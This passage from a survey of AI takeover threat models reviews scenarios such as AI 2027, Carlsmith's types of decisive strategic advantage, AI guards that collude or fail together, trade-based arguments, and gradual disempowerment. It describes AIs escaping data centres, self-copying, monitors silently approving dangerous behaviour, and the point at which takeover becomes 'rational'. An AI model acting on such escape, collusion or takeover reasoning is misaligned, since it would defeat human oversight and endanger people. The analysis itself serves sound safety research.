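In *AI 2027*, people also lose control of their future before they die. December 2027 is the last month in which they have any plausible chance of keeping control, and the factories don't exist yet, so they lose it because they trust and depend on Agent-5. The robots matter later, because they allow the AI to do without people.

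The story works only if the build-up is extremely fast. The authors compare several doubling times. The world economy doubles about every twenty years, and China has sometimes doubled its economy in less than ten. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and some plants and insects double within weeks. By the end of 2028, a robot economy like the story's would double in about a year on its own, and somewhat faster by buying from the human economy.

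A rough calculation shows how much this number matters. Suppose the zones are making a million robots a month at the start of 2029, and their output grows at a steady rate until the AI turns against humanity in mid-2030.

| Doubling time of output | Robots built in those 18 months |
|---|---|
| One year | 32 million |
| Eight months | 43 million |
| Three months | 270 million |
| A month and a half | 9 billion |

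In the story, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which would cut the doubling time from twenty years to about eight months. At that rate there would be around 43 million new robots by the time of the takeover, in a world with more than three billion workers. That may be enough robots to keep an AI's computers running, but it seems too few to fill all the special zones and large parts of the ocean, unless each robot did the work of many people or growth sped up much more near the end.

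In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explains why he and his co-authors expect such speed. Sceptics see two bottlenecks: AI progress needs more computing power, and automation needs time to build factories and get permits. If both limits hold, AI and industry improve each other gradually over decades. Alexander and his co-authors dispute the limit on AI progress because smarter researchers can get more out of existing computers. In their scenario, superintelligence therefore arrives before the factories and plans them. A human-level system directing the same build-up would have worse designs and make more mistakes, so it would probably take much longer.

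In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus calls the scenario conceivable but thinks there is only a very small chance that events will match it exactly. The same is true of any scenario this detailed, including good ones. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits the scenario with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. That is decent evidence that its authors understand AI software, but much weaker evidence about how quickly robots can build a mine.

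### Whether intelligence finds a way

MIRI would still expect a misaligned superintelligence to win even if nanofactories turned out to be impossible and robot industry grew slowly. Its researchers often explain this with chess. You can predict that a much stronger player will beat you even though you can't predict their moves, because if you could, you would be just as strong. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a similar comparison to explain why their forecast gets less certain once the AI is better than people at most things.

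MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives some reasons to expect a large gap in ability between AI and people. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against a professional to never losing one. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch, without training on human games, and could beat any human after three days. MIRI expects AI to surpass people by a wide margin in science, economics and war too.

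Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, finds superintelligence plausible but argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that it would still face physical limits. He complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to how AI becomes misaligned, but only two or three vague paragraphs to the killing. He thinks these scenarios treat the world as something an AI can hack like a computer. Moving enough material around the planet to build a machine civilisation would, he argues, take a long time however clever the planner is. He also thinks an AI could not prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without somebody noticing.

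Others have questioned the chess comparison. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that better long-term planning is less of an advantage in the real world than in a game, because the world is so hard to predict. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal notes that Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never hurt his chess, because someone can excel in one area and have serious flaws in others. An AI could likewise be brilliant at its job but bad at taking over the world. But titotal acknowledges that developers may train AI in many of the skills a takeover requires, such as strategic planning and getting people to do things.

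A chess player with only a king left can never checkmate anyone, even with perfect play. MIRI's argument therefore works only if the AI starts with enough resources or can get them. This leaves a serious gap if the AI is a program on a guarded computer, but a much smaller one in *AI 2027*, where governments and investors keep giving the AI more resources because they think it is on their side.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gives some support to both sides. A general in 1900 could not have named the weapon that would end a world war in 1945, but would have been wrong to conclude that no such weapon was possible. This is MIRI's point. Kaveh's point is that the United States needed more than knowledge of the physics to build the bombs. It also needed enormous factories and, at the peak, around 130,000 workers. Most of those workers did not know what they were making,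 which shows that a large industrial project can go ahead while nearly all the people working on it are unaware of its purpose.

Kaveh's objection about materials is strongest against sudden takeovers. It applies to every plan that needs a lot of physical equipment, including plans nobody has thought of, so an AI can't avoid it just by being inventive. It also casts doubt on how quickly the robot economy grows in *AI 2027*. But it mostly affects the timing, because the AI still ends up with the factories if the build-up takes twenty years instead of two and people keep helping with it.

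Detection is harder to judge. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the technology in the scenario would also help defenders. Better protection against airborne infection could stop diseases from spreading, and constant genetic testing for new viruses would make a quiet worldwide outbreak very difficult. A civilisation close to building nanobots could presumably do both. This is a good reply if people, or AI systems loyal to them, run the defences. In the scenario's "race" ending, the misaligned AI has already captured the governments that would have to respond, so even if an outbreak were detected, there might be no one in a position to act.

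Kaveh also disputes only the prediction of extinction. In *AI 2027*, people lose control of their future more than two years before the AI attacks. If Kaveh is right that the attack would fail or never come, people might live much longer, but they would still have to regain control from a system that runs the economy and advises their leaders.

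## 2024: Whether the advantage must belong to one AI

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs take over together, through the successor they design. Bostrom's argument was mostly about a single AI that outgrows everyone else, and a lot of later writing also focused on a single AI. If several AIs can hold a decisive strategic advantage together, keeping each one too weak to take over alone is not enough to prevent a takeover.

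### Carlsmith's four types

In June 2024 Carlsmith distinguished four types of decisive strategic advantage. All four use the "succeeds if it tries" definition, but they differ in how many AIs must take part and whether those AIs must work together.

An AI has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology plan is an example. Once an AI has this advantage, disaster requires only that it try to take over. Carlsmith thinks people might well be able to prevent any AI from reaching this position, and that they should try to do so by keeping the rest of the world, including other AIs, strong enough to stop any single system. That would be difficult if an AI could copy or improve itself very quickly.

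A set of AIs has a *coordination* advantage if they are able to work together and would succeed if they did. Cotra's rival armies could be an example, if the American and Chinese systems that run them turned on both governments. Disaster requires all the necessary AIs to want a takeover and to coordinate on it. Carlsmith thinks this kind of advantage is harder to avoid, because people will probably rely on some AIs to keep others in check. People could delay it by relying on AIs less, or by making it hard for AIs to coordinate, at least while the AIs are only somewhat better than humans.

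In a *short-term correlation* advantage, humanity would lose control if the AIs all sought power within a short period, even without working together. For example, in the first week of a war, one AI might escape from a data centre, another might stop taking orders from its company, and a third might take over a power grid. They might know nothing about each other, or even be fighting each other, but people couldn't deal with all three at once. This kind of advantage is even harder to avoid, since cutting off communication between the AIs doesn't prevent it.

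A *long-term correlation* advantage means that humanity would lose control even if the AIs' attempts were spread over a long period. For example, one AI might escape and start copying itself onto servers in one country, and six months later an unrelated AI might do the same in another. If this happens often enough, and people never fully get rid of the escaped AIs, humanity eventually loses control. This is more dangerous than the short-term kind, because the timing of the AIs' attempts hardly has to match. But Carlsmith thinks it is easier to avoid, because people have time to deal with one AI before the next one acts.

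The risk therefore depends heavily on how long people take to contain a rogue AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that five AIs will each go rogue at a random moment in the next five years, and that humanity loses control only if all five are loose at the same time. If people take a month to contain each AI, the chance of losing control is about 1 in 2.6 million. It rises to about 0.7% if they take a year and about 9% if they take two.

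The timing of these attempts may be correlated, though. As in Christiano's correlated automation failure, a war or natural disaster could improve the odds for many AIs at once. One AI's attempt could also trigger others by weakening the defenders, or by prompting a crackdown that would leave the remaining AIs worse off if they waited. Some AIs might join a rebellion they didn't help plan because they hope for a share of the gains, which makes it harder to distinguish coordinated from uncoordinated takeovers.

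Saklakov conjectures that peace in a world of many advanced AIs probably requires all of them to prefer not to attempt a takeover, because a single defector could draw in the rest. This guess extends a proof about one AI facing one united human authority. It seems a bit too pessimistic as a general rule, since a weak defector might lose before the others joined it.

### When many copies count as one AI

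Whether an advantage is unilateral depends on what counts as one AI. In 2024 Carlsmith treated a group of running AIs as a single agent if they were working towards the same outcome in the world and had a common origin. By this rule, an AI counts as the same agent as any copies or updated versions that share its goal, and any successor it trains to share that goal. AIs from different companies are separate agents even if their goals happen to be similar.

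Copies are also separate agents if each wants power for itself. Carlsmith compares this with cloning a person. A selfish person's clones would each look after themselves, while an altruist's clones would all work toward the same goal.

Carlsmith later switched to a simpler rule, which counts each copy of a model's weights as a separate AI. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves. This rule also has odd results. If several copies of the model contributed to a chatbot's answer, you would have been talking to several AIs. And if one AI escapes, copies itself and takes over with the copies' help, Carlsmith is still inclined to call the takeover unilateral, because it started with one AI.

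The choice of rule can change the answer to a safety question even when the facts are the same. Suppose Karnofsky's 300 million copies share a goal and could take over together. Under the 2024 rule they are one agent with a unilateral advantage, while under the later rule they are 300 million AIs with a coordination advantage. A developer who promised that no single AI would be able to take over would have broken the promise under the 2024 rule but might have kept it under the later one.

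Carlsmith suggests tracking the factors that make the number of AIs matter: how easily they can coordinate, whether they would want to, and how correlated their alignment is. Copies of a model still have to communicate, and developers can monitor their messages. But copies are likely to share any misalignment, so an AI that a different company trained by different methods is probably a better check on a misaligned AI than another copy of it.

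### When only AIs can restrain an AI

It may seem that people can avoid a takeover by setting powerful AIs to guard each other. Carlsmith considers an argument that this only moves the problem:

1. At some point, developers will build an AI so powerful that only other powerful AIs can stop it from taking over.
2. If those other AIs stopped opposing it, it would succeed.
3. So the AI and its guards could take over together if they all chose to.

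One reason to expect step 1 is Cotra's point that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI. Another is that if an AI's work is too complicated for people to follow, they may need a second AI to check it.

Carlsmith thinks step 1 is likely but not certain. AI tools that have no goals, ordinary software that people can verify, or people themselves could do some of the guarding. In some areas, defence may also be so much easier than attack that a weaker guard is good enough. Carlsmith adds that many guard duties, such as checking code for hidden weaknesses, don't require long-term plans. An AI that only cares about the very near future could do them, and it would have little reason to attempt a takeover that would benefit it only a year later.

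Even if step 1 is true, the argument doesn't show that the AIs can coordinate, which a coordination advantage requires. AIs that guard each other may still have no private way to communicate, or no way to find out which of the others are misaligned. Similarly, four bank guards may be able to empty the vault together, but they are unlikely to do it if none of them dares to suggest it.

The gap is smaller than it looks, however, because a guard doesn't have to do much to help a great deal. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI that is supposed to report dangerous behaviour by another AI recognises the behaviour but approves it. The two might manage this without communicating, if each correctly predicts what the other will do.

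Guards that can't coordinate may also fail at about the same time for separate reasons. Suppose company A's best model goes rogue, and people ask company B's best model to help stop it. Company B's model then goes rogue as well, without helping the first one or expecting help from it. Preventing coordination therefore removes the coordination advantage but can leave a short-term correlation advantage.

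Carlsmith uses the term *global vulnerability condition* for any situation in which humans stay in control only because AIs choose not to seize power or because people are actively blocking their attempts. He expects AI development to lead to such a condition by default, even if no single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Humanity could be vulnerable to a group of AIs without losing control to them. Someone who predicts a takeover by several AIs has to explain more than someone who predicts a takeover by one, including why all of them would be misaligned and why they would join each other instead of an alliance that includes people. Carlsmith points out that a large enough group of people could steal everything any one person owns. They mostly don't, partly because of morals and the law, but also because they would have to organise the theft and agree on a victim, and each would get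 very little.

### Five AIs that must all defect

As with the three AI systems that could each run a country's grid, guards protect people much less if they tend to fail together. Suppose, as an illustration that isn't Carlsmith's, that a takeover requires five AIs to defect and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If they choose independently, the chance that all five defect is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

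Now suppose that the developers all used the same training method, and that it either works on all five AIs or fails and all five defect. Each AI still has a 10% chance of defecting, but the chance that all five do is also 10%, which is 10,000 times higher than if they defected independently.

Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance of a shared cause that makes all five defect, and let r be the chance that any one of them defects if there is no such cause. Then

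P(all five defect) = c + (1 − c) × r^5.

If c is 1%, r has to be about 9.1% to keep each AI's overall chance of defecting at 10%. The chance that all five defect is then just over 1%, a thousand times what it would be if they defected independently, and almost all of it comes from c. Adding a hundred more guards would barely reduce that chance if the same cause affected them too. Halving c, for example by training the guards in different ways, would cut it roughly in half.

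Nobody knows what c is for real systems. Different companies use broadly similar techniques, so c is probably well above zero. It is hard to estimate c by testing one AI at a time, because each AI defects 10% of the time in all the cases above.

### Whether many AIs would be safer than one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many AIs coexist, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. People might also ally with AIs that don't share their values, as small countries do with large ones.

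The step from a 10% chance that an AI is aligned to 10% of all AIs being aligned assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If the AIs are all aligned or all misaligned together, a world with a thousand of them still has a 90% chance that none is aligned, so it is no safer than a world with one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that many AIs could be more dangerous than one, because they might fight long wars in which people die as bystanders, but on balance they still prefer many.

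They then ask which outcome is more likely, using a model with three lengths of time. Suppose one AI starts to develop before another and wants to disable it. The leader succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out its attack, defence time is how long the other AI needs to protect itself, and lag is how far the other AI is behind. If an attack takes six days, a defence takes three and the lag is 60 days, the leader wins easily. If an attack takes 30 days and the lag is 15, the other AI is ready on day 18 and survives.

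The length of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome in this model, because both AIs have to go through it. But Bostrom thought a lead of a few months would matter much more in a fast takeoff. The views differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume an attack either arrives in time or doesn't, while for Bostrom the outcome depends on how much more capable the leader is. The model suits a cyberattack better than a conventional war, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say it shouldn't be used for a conflict between AIs and people.

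With only two AIs, they lean towards expecting a single winner. Attackers in cyberspace seem to have an advantage when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness the defender missed. A single winner is less likely with many AIs, because a would-be ruler has to defeat every rival. If it has a 90% chance against each of ten, and the results are independent, it beats all ten only about 35% of the time. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to prepare a defence, because a stronger AI might be about to attack it.

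Building as many advanced AIs as possible would also have drawbacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that more projects would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous AI, and harder to detect and disable any that escapes. Making the AIs more varied could help prevent one from defeating the rest, but a method for aligning one might then not work on another.

The AIs' ability to make deals has mixed effects too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mostly assume that AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining, because they would have reasons to mislead each other about their strength and to break their promises. If that is right, people are more likely to become casualties of wars between AIs, but the AIs will also find it harder to form an alliance against people. Both effects would reverse if AIs learned to trust each other's promises.

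### Barnett's case for competition and trade

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, has two objections to the idea that AIs will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it. One is that a single party rarely holds all the power among competitors. Wealth among individuals, power among countries and revenue among companies are all unequal, but one party very rarely has more than 80% of the total. Barnett therefore thinks a single AI, or a united group of AIs, is unlikely to be able to conquer everyone else.

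Barnett doesn't expect AIs to unite just because they are AIs. Different companies will train them, customers will adapt them to different jobs, and even copies of the same AI might each look out for themselves. Barnett accepts that AIs will get better at coordinating, but expects this to happen gradually enough for people to see power becoming concentrated and respond before the harm is extreme. Barnett would leave any later danger from perfectly coordinated AIs to our smarter descendants.

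One commenter asked Barnett why the comparison leaves out biological species, since humans have far more than 80% of the power among animals even though they constantly compete with each other. Another commenter pointed out that Spain could conquer much of the New World while quarrelling with England, so AIs might take humanity's resources without forming a single group. Barnett replied that Spain and the peoples it conquered had separate laws and little shared history, while AIs will develop inside human institutions.

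Both comparisons are fairly weak evidence. Companies and countries are made up of people with roughly similar abilities, but future competitors may not have similar abilities. Species differ more in ability, but chimpanzees never wrote the laws that humans live under. The commenters' doubts that people would respond in time seem stronger to me than the species comparison suggests, because people have seen the harms of climate change and ransomware for years without stopping either.

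Barnett also objects that conquest would usually be a bad choice even for an AI that could manage it. War uses up resources and might fail. An AI that wants paperclips could sell its work, get very rich and buy an enormous number of them. Humans' weakness makes them easy to defeat, but it also means an AI would gain little by defeating them. Barnett expects AIs to compromise and trade under laws descended from ours, which would let people keep substantial rights and property.

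Several replies concern how much the winner would gain. If the winner can use the resources of the whole solar system, a war that sets it back by fifty years may matter little. People would also remain an indirect threat for as long as they could build new AIs with different goals. And a system of law protects the weak only if those with the most physical force choose to respect it or somebody else can make them.

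Barnett took another reply more seriously. Misaligned AIs might have an advantage over people for only a short time, because developers are about to replace them or aligned AIs are catching up. People would find it hard to hand over a large share of power peacefully that quickly. If AIs could own property but not vote, and came to own 95% of all capital within a few years, governments might well tax that wealth away. An AI that expected this could decide to fight while it still had the chance. Barnett suggested reducing the danger by giving AIs legal rights and making institutions flexible enough to adapt.

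Barnett tentatively put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at about 10%, and thought it might be significantly higher in the very long run. Critics noted that fifty years could bring as much change as thousands of years of earlier history if AI greatly speeds up events.

### When takeover is the rational choice

Carlsmith's later account of the incentives, which uses the example of an employee who might rob her company, supports part of Barnett's case, because under it a good chance of success is not enough to make a takeover worthwhile.

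The number of routes to power an AI has also matters. Suppose developers have given an AI a strong aversion to lying. That aversion may stop it if its only route to power involves deceiving its operators, but if it has a thousand routes, it can probably find one that doesn't involve anything it counts as a lie. Imperfect training is therefore more useful while an AI has few options. Carlsmith thinks many discussions neglect this combination of limited options and partly good motives.

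An AI that needs allies also has to share the prize. In the formula used earlier for when an AI should act, success was worth 100, failure −50 and carrying on quietly 10, so the AI acted once its chance of success passed 40%. If it has to split the prize equally with four other AIs, and a fifth of the prize is worth a fifth as much to it, success is worth only 20 and the threshold rises to about 86%. Five AIs could therefore hold a coordination advantage and all prefer not to use it. This is less reassuring if they share a goal, because then none of them loses anything by sharing the prize.

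### Whether trade would go on protecting people

Thompson (2025) formally models Barnett's side in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. A superintelligence that cares nothing for people wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. If a government can punish theft and would find it worthwhile, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but people can move their production to a rival AI's territory, it still has a reason not to take everything.

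With invented numbers, suppose that stealing everything gives the AI 100 this year and only 10 in each later year, because people leave. Taking a moderate share gives it 40 every year. In Thompson's model, the AI takes the moderate share if

d × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

where d is how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. It restrains itself if d is at least two-thirds. So competition between AIs can protect people even if none of the AIs is aligned.

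If the AIs collude, or one is far stronger than the rest, people can't leave. Thompson argues that a patient AI would then tax people rather than ruin them, as a sensible dictator would, because ruined people produce less zinc. Even an AI with only one chance to take something might pay people in advance if they refused to produce more than they needed to survive. In this model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future. Thompson therefore warns that making AIs short-sighted, which some safety researchers recommend, could backfire.

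This optimism is fairly bleak, because people who live permanently under an AI that taxes them as it likes have been disempowered, even if they are well fed. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would keep its slaves productive.

The model also assumes that the AI goes on wanting what people produce. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines what happens when it needs them less and less. Let N be the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let D be the share of its output that the AI would lose without their cooperation, and C the share they could destroy in a conflict. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them that well off only if

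N < D + C.

Suppose people need 5% of all resources. If the AI would lose 20% of its output without them, there is room for a deal. If it would lose 2%, and people could destroy another 1%, the AI would lose more by leaving them 5% than by doing without them. The share people could destroy also tends to shrink as the AI grows, because destroying ten data centres hurts an AI with twenty far more than an AI with ten thousand.

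Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so the AI gains by leaving some tasks to them even if it is better at everything. Mohseni answers that this only makes D greater than zero. People need D to be large enough to cover what they use. Competition between AIs for human workers doesn't solve this either, since it can raise what people get only up to D.

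Mohseni assumes that AI will become less dependent on people as it becomes more capable, and doesn't try to prove it. The benchmark is also quite demanding, because people could be worse off than before AI and still be alive and free. But the model shows that Barnett's argument works only if AIs go on depending on people or something other than trade protects people.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein have proposed giving AIs legal rights to own property and make contracts, so that they gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Mohseni objects that these rights prevent conflict only while the AIs gain more from trading with people than from breaking the rules. Once they don't, someone has to enforce the law, and if the enforcer is another AI, people again depend on that AI's goals.

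AI enforcers can also stop working rather suddenly. In Mohseni's model, aligned AIs leave some resources to people, while misaligned AIs keep everything and so grow faster unless monitors catch them. If aligned AIs leave people 20%, and the monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate all they have, the misaligned AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer misaligned AIs as more of the monitors become misaligned. With these numbers, misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than 60% of the population and take over if they make up more. If the monitors caught only a quarter at first, the tipping point would be 20%.

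Barnett has also argued that an AI which no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, provided the AI can get what it wants without using anything people have. If it wants people's land and energy, it can make them worse off without starting a war, by outbidding them.

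## 2024 to 2026: Losing control without any AI winning a contest

Several writers go further than Mohseni and argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI tries to take over and no single event is decisive. If they are right, showing that no AI could win a contest with humanity rules out only some of the ways AI could lead to disaster.

### Technology that nobody can stop

An early version of this view looks at what a technology does to the world, whatever its goals. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if people could not stop or reverse the change afterwards, even if everyone alive agreed that they should. People might still be able to steer the change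 a little.

A prepotent technology doesn't need a strategy, or even much intelligence. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that kills a large animal without being smarter than it. The virus copies itself faster than the immune system can respond, and the animal dies as a side effect. An AI that copied itself and used up the Earth's resources quickly enough could do the same to us. An AI might also become prepotent by outdoing all the world's scientists and engineers together, or by manipulating nations into giving up their resources.

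An AI can be prepotent without having a decisive strategic advantage. The virus-like AI, for example, has no plan for dominating anyone. Conversely, an AI that could take over but never tries may have a decisive strategic advantage without being prepotent, because it changes nothing.

A system can also become prepotent after its developers release it. In one example, group A runs an AI that manages machine-learning work online and lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that provides that ability. The AI finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes prepotent, although neither group built a prepotent system.

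Critch and Krueger think an unstoppable change to the Earth would probably kill us unless somebody took great care to prevent that. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, liquid water and complicated food, while machines can work on Mars. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent technology "misaligned" if humanity cannot survive it, so they use the word to describe the technology's effects rather than its goals.

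The definition doesn't show that anyone could build what it describes. Kaveh's objection about moving material around the planet applies here too, since a program that only copies itself from computer to computer changes little outside those computers.

### Harms that build up

Critch and Krueger's technology becomes unstoppable at a particular moment, even if nobody notices it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a path to catastrophe that has no such moment. A *decisive* risk, in this terminology, is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An *accumulative* risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. ("Decisive" here describes the event, and says nothing about any AI's lead.)

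Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a "perfect storm MISTER" scenario set in 2040, where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everybody, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

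Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Minor faults in AI systems become serious and spread to hospitals and communication networks. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The scenario depends on society being much easier to topple in 2040 than it was before the smaller harms built up. A small invented model shows how that could happen. Let D be the unrepaired damage to society, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let h be the new damage that AI adds each year. Suppose that society repairs

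0.4 × D × (1 − D/100)

each year. More damage means more to repair, but badly damaged institutions are also worse at repairing things. Repair therefore peaks at 10 a year, when D is 50, and then declines. Damage settles at the level where repair equals h, unless a shock pushes it so high that repair can no longer keep up.

| New damage each year (h) | Level at which damage settles | Shock needed for collapse |
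|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 77 |
| 7 | 23 | 55 |
| 9 | 34 | 32 |
| 9.9 | 45 | 10 |
| 11 | Never settles | None |

A society with h = 7 recovers from a shock of 35, while one with h = 9 collapses. Near the limit, a small increase in yearly damage greatly reduces the shock that society can survive. But the model assumes a point of no return, which a sceptic would dispute.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a crisis can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That is a good reason to expect a global crisis but a weaker reason to expect a permanent one, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, the scenario mostly raises P(C), the chance of a catastrophe, and has less bearing on Q, the chance of avoiding extinction,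 permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment afterwards.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes a related scenario in which AI causes several kinds of harm that worsen one another and together amount to a catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI has insatiable goals. These assumptions exclude Bostrom's scenario.

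Most of the argument rests on Bales's suggestion that some of the harms would weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality and unemployment can cause unrest and weaken the state. Constant emergencies use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so they have less reason to fix what is going wrong. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. In the small model, each of these would reduce how much society repairs each year.

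Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and leaves aside possibilities such as AI helping cyber defence more than attack. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, so the paper gives little idea of how likely one is.

### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose control in a world that is rich and peaceful. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen as AI replaces human labour and thinking. Governments, companies and other institutions serve people partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to worry that they might refuse to cooperate. It has less reason to worry if AI can do their work.

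Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike would quickly put it in serious trouble. If that share falls to 5% because AI companies pay most of the tax, the government can ignore the strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state in this position to have little incentive to keep representing its citizens. AI would also give it much more influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for citizens to organise. The problem resembles the one in Mohseni's model, except that here the state stops needing people.

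Some oil-rich states already rely little on taxing their citizens and give them little say. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work. So losing one source of influence doesn't necessarily mean losing the others, though AI could weaken several at once.

Competition could push institutions in this direction even if nobody wants it to. If a company that lets AI make important decisions is faster and cheaper than one that has people approve each of them, it takes the other company's customers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an earlier stage, in which people working alone compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. It suggests that if the teams outcompete them, but AI distorts the values behind the teams' work, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human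 values while people are still doing some of it.

Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader doubted that people would lose control if everyone had an aligned AI that represented their interests and managed their assets. One of the paper's authors replied that even fully aligned personal AIs might not solve collective action problems in people's favour. For example, two countries with perfectly loyal advisers can still end up in an arms race, because each adviser correctly warns against disarming alone.

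The reply shows that loyal AI wouldn't guarantee a good outcome. But loyal advisers would help a lot. They could warn people early and help them negotiate, and many arms races have ended in treaties. The harder problem may be ensuring that everyone has such an adviser and enough property for it to manage.

Another reader, commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment*, thought the same pressures were more likely to concentrate power in some humans, or in plainly misaligned AIs, than to disempower everybody. This seems likely, at least at first. Even if a government no longer needs its citizens, somebody still owns the data centres and gives the orders. The owners would lose control only if they too handed over their decisions, whether by choice or because competition forced them to.

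### Apollo's three degrees

"Loss of control" can mean anything from a deleted file to human extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to order these outcomes in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

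They wanted to place each scenario by its *severity* (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its *persistence* (how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing). They used cost as a stand-in for both, but the cost of persistence was hard to work out separately, so they used the same figure twice. The 12 scenarios therefore lie along a diagonal, and readers can't use the graph to tell a severe harm that lasts a week from a mild one that lasts a century.

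| Degree | What it covers | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | 0 | An AI deletes a company's database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain with difficulty | 8 | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and recovery is slow |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity | 4 | Human extinction |

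The line between the first two degrees is at about $1.4 billion, a figure based on a US government threshold for an event of national importance. The costs of the 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to about $550 trillion, so all of them are well above that line.

Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. The graph therefore omits the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people are alive and perhaps comfortable but have no say. That outcome could be as permanent as extinction while costing very little in dollars.

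Their other main idea is the *state of vulnerability*, in which society has an advanced AI that has, or could get, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a bounded or strict loss of control once a catalyst appears. They compare it to a bomb that needs only a spark. People could create this state by giving AI more and more critical work, or an AI could create it by acquiring resources that nobody meant it to have.

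The catalyst might be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault that involves no wrong goal. For example, when users asked some early GPT models what a certain rare string of letters referred to, their output explained the word "distribute" instead. That error was harmless in a chatbot, but an equally strange one could do harm in a system that runs a power grid.

If the catalyst is misalignment and the result is extinction, the state of vulnerability is very close to a decisive strategic advantage by Carlsmith's definition, because the AI would succeed if it tried. In other cases, the state of vulnerability requires much less. A few billion dollars of damage is far below even Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths, and in a malfunction the AI doesn't try to do anything. A malfunction seems much less likely to kill everyone, because a broken system doesn't look for ways around people's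 efforts to stop it.

Stix and colleagues think that a society in this state would be very unlikely to avoid losing control forever, because nobody can rule out every malfunction. Their conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a catalyst is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that one ever happens is about 2%. Stix and colleagues accept that people might hold off disaster indefinitely through testing, monitoring and emergency plans. They also recommend restricting where people use an AI, what tools it has and what it may do. These restrictions help even when nobody knows the AI's goals.

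### Losing control that nobody gains

Stix and colleagues classify the ways of losing control but don't define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, controlling the things around you isn't enough, because a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

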